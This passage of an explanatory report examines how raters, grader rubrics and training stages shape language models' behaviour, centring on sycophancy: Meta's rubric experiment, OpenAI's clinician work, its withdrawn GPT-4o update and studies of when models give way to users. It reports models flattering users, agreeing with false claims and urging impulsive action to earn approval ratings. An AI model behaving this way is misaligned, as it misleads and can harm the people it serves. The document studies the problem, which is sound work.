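It is harder to say which models were better. A higher score for emotional awareness means that GPT-4o-mini rated the answers higher. Two human experts agreed with its ratings on about 85% of 50 answers, but those ratings could still match liberals' idea of emotional awareness more closely than conservatives'. If each group had judged the finished models, it might have preferred the ones trained on its own ratings.

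The effects may also be larger than for ordinary questions. The prompts concerned gender, and the researchers told an uncensored model to write some answers as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Such answers probably divide liberals and conservatives more than advice about ibuprofen would.

The same study offers a rough comparison between the choice of raters and some technical choices.

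| What the researchers changed | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | 0.139 |

The comparisons aren't perfectly matched. The yes/no version dropped neutral ratings and the majority vote merged several ratings into one, so both left less data. The last comparison also involved training for emotional awareness as well as toxicity. Still, the raters' gender had a smaller effect than any of the three decisions engineers usually make.

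German and American participants didn't differ significantly in how they rated any of the five qualities, and Ali and colleagues didn't train separate models for the two countries. Comparable experiments on raters' professions are hard to find. An obvious experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of medical answers, one on doctors' choices and the other on laypeople's, and then check both copies' advice against a current medical reference. Without such an experiment, the evidence that expert raters make a model's advice safer is mostly companies' before-and-after comparisons.

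### Changing only the grader's rubric

In an experiment at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) changed the AI grader's rubric but kept the model, prompts and training algorithm the same. The experiment, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They searched a list of about 3,600 values for 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers.

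Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with an average of 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral grader. The difference between the paired copies went the same way for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points. The average difference rose from 1.7 points at step 500 to 3.0 at step 1,000 and was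 still growing when training stopped.

The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these rubrics because they expected one. When they tried 20 values at random, the difference had no consistent direction. Most of this model's sycophancy didn't depend on the rubric, since the figure was already 37.9% with the neutral grader. A badly worded rubric seems to add a few points.

Replacing the AI grader with people doesn't necessarily make a model more balanced. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) examined how well models reproduce the values of people in different countries. It reports that training on human-labelled preferences preserved accuracy more consistently than training on GPT-labelled ones, but that neither kind of label systematically made the models equally accurate across countries.

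### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped it change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. The work covered severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI described five steps:

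1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Reduce the risks by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and make further changes where needed.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe these conversations and the answers it does and doesn't want. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that harms the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When a user seems delusional, the model should respond kindly without confirming the belief. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply takes the fear seriously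 but states that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

The clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' answers, and gave general advice. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence. OpenAI had begun to define and measure the problem before outside experts reviewed its definitions, and it kept the final decision.

In the results OpenAI published, the automated tests and the estimates for real conversations compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, but the clinicians compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o. The third column below shows the automated scores converted into the same form as the other results.

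| Area | Compliant answers in automated tests | Fall in non-compliant answers in those tests | Estimated fall in real conversations | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

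The AI grader found an 89% fall in failures compared with the August version, while clinicians found a 39% fall compared with GPT-4o. Because the baselines differ, the gap doesn't show that the grader was more generous. For example, suppose everyone agreed that the August version failed on 73% of the conversations about severe symptoms, GPT-4o on 13% and the October version on 8%. The fall would be 89% compared with the August version and 38% compared with GPT-4o. The real figures also come from different sets of conversations, with more than 1,000 in the automated test and 677 judged by clinicians.

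The design of the automated tests probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models didn't yet give ideal answers, and says the error rates aren't representative of ordinary use. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 100 of 1,000 conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the 100 conversations the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%.

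The addendum reports several self-harm tests, so the category name alone doesn't show which test a score comes from. Scores rose from 77% to 91% on one test, from 87% to 93% on another, and from 81% to 89% on a third.

A rise from 27% to 92% is still strong evidence that the model learned to do more of what OpenAI wanted, but it can't show that OpenAI wanted the right thing. OpenAI says it uses the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so anything they omit could be missing from both the training and the test. For example, if they don't require an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, a model could score 100% and still fail to meet the standard of the psychiatrist who insisted on one.

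The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of quality, because clinicians can object to an answer that the guide allows. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians judged by the taxonomy or their own standards, whether they knew which model wrote each answer, or whether the people who wrote the ideal answers also rated the results.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair. OpenAI doesn't publish the proportion of answers they called desirable, which is needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If they called half of the answers desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

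OpenAI also doesn't say how it counted answers on which clinicians disagreed, and this could change the headline result. Suppose two clinicians judge 100 answers from each model. They both reject 30 of the old model's answers and 15 of the new model's, and they disagree on 25 from each. If an answer counts as undesired only when both clinicians reject it, undesired answers fall by 50%. If one rejection is enough, they fall by 27%, from 55 to 40.

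The project also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians. OpenAI changed its guides, training and parts of the product, and published no comparison with a model trained without the clinicians' help. It could have made many of the same gains by writing a clearer policy and training on more examples of distress.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Six months earlier, OpenAI had given users' approval too much influence in an update to GPT-4o. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

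OpenAI introduced the reward based on users' ratings, described earlier, together with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem. It believes the ratings probably made it worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who plans to quit their job tomorrow with no savings may immediately give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises their courage. They won't find out for months whether the advice was good, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating.

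OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. These expert testers designed model behaviour and knew the Model Spec well, so their expertise differed from a clinician's.

Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. It therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good test scores and approval from users. It decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

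The trial with users was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would do well on that measure, so users' approval didn't contradict the testers' concerns.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, let problems with behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't say it would stop training on users' ratings.

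OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings. The account is better evidence about the decision to launch, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a staff warning that it didn't heed.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that people like to be agreed with and models learn this from their choices. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, credit this explanation to Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 traced the behaviour to reward models that favoured agreement, a preference that further training amplified. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that nobody had fully traced how people's comparisons lead to a biased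 reward and how that reward makes a model more sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how much answers agreed with the user in three public preference datasets. One is Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Another is Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public who compare models online. The third is Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset.

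| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Only the first two show a real preference, and it is not strong.

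Favoring agreeable answers was often reasonable, because many of the users' claims were correct. But when a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, voters in Chatbot Arena still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred to see the user corrected.

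Higher stakes had no consistent effect either. The overall margin in favour of agreement was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in Anthropic's data (2.9 points versus 12.5).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' instructions explain part of the contrast between datasets. Zhang and colleagues told the Community Alignment raters to follow their own opinions and to talk to the model about something related to their values. These instructions may have made them think harder than casual Chatbot Arena voters about whether a claim deserved support. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and models, so nobody can attribute the contrast to the instructions alone.

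Even careful raters could teach a model to flatter people. Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and raters always prefer the accurate answer. The answer that agrees with the user wins 90 times out of 100. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may learn to score agreement highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train models on the three datasets to see whether it happens. They recommend checking how many of the users' claims in a dataset are valid and rebalancing the data before training.

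### When sycophancy appears during training

Yao and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy by testing 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the end of pre-training to release. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured what happened when a user suggested a wrong answer.

A suggestion included in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", influenced every model, including those that had only been pre-trained. The pre-trained models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. No rater had taught them this, so they presumably learned it from ordinary human writing.

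Counting how often models change their answers can hide this influence. Suppose a wrong suggestion reduces a model's preference for the right answer by two points of log-odds. A pre-trained model that preferred the right answer by one point will switch, but a released model that preferred it by five points won't. The released model looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion shifted both models' preferences equally. In the experiment, later training made models' preferences for their answers much stronger, so they often changed fewer of them.

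The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the models with later training switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

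This tendency to give way came from the training done after pre-training, but not only from preference pairs. It appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers and hasn't yet learned from comparisons. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version that had been through only supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 models, giving way became more common at every stage. Preference data can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the rest of the training.

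The experiment tested mostly small models, which answered with one letter without reasoning first, and no conversation went beyond the user's first reply. A larger model that explains its answer might defend it better.

### Questions that divide raters

The *Diverging Preferences* experiments, described earlier, suggest that ordinary reward models usually don't detect when raters disagree.

Suppose every doctor prefers an answer that tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, while doctors split 55 to 45 over whether a reply about insomnia should mention medication. If the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by the same margin in both cases, training pushes the language model equally hard towards each preferred answer. The model will learn to favour one side of the insomnia question almost as reliably as it learns to recommend the ambulance, and its answer won't show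 that doctors disagree. The experiments tested reward models, not the language models trained with them, so they don't show how often users receive answers like this.

Predicting each rater separately could reveal the split, but the predictions may be least accurate for the people whose views are most often lost. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these methods were more accurate for raters who agreed more with others. They were not significantly more accurate for raters who had supplied more training labels. The result is a correlation, and people with unusual opinions may also be less consistent, but it suggests that collecting more labels from a dissenting doctor wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

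### Effects that don't come from raters

A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of the leanings it had before training on raters' choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training reward models from different language models, including Llama and Gemma, on identical data with identical settings. The finished reward models favoured different values. The researchers also varied the source and amount of preference data to see whether more of it would remove the differences, and they describe the inherited biases as durable.

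*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar effect on a smaller scale. Reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference data also mattered, because reward models trained on data from the Tülu project ranked Tülu's answers higher than models trained on another dataset did. But the starting model still had an effect when the researchers separated the results by training data.

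These leanings may matter most on questions that divide raters. If doctors split 50/50 between two answers, their choices don't train the reward model to score either one higher, and a preference left over from pre-training could determine which answer users see. Neither project tested this, but researchers could easily do so by training reward models from different starting points on the same evenly split pairs.

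Political leanings can survive later training too. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the pre-trained and released versions of Llama 3.1 8B and argues that alignment training is shallow and leaves the model's partisan structure intact. The comparison is less useful for judging the effect of raters, because the released model was also trained to follow instructions, which could also explain differences between the two versions.

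Some sycophancy comes from what a model is told about the user rather than from its training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models the same messages with and without a short profile of the user, like one that a chatbot's memory might supply. Adding the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a different person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real conversations.

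The GPT-4o update changed how the model used memory as well as how it learned from ratings. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Some of the flattery that users noticed may therefore have come from information the chatbot had stored about them, and better raters wouldn't have removed that flattery.
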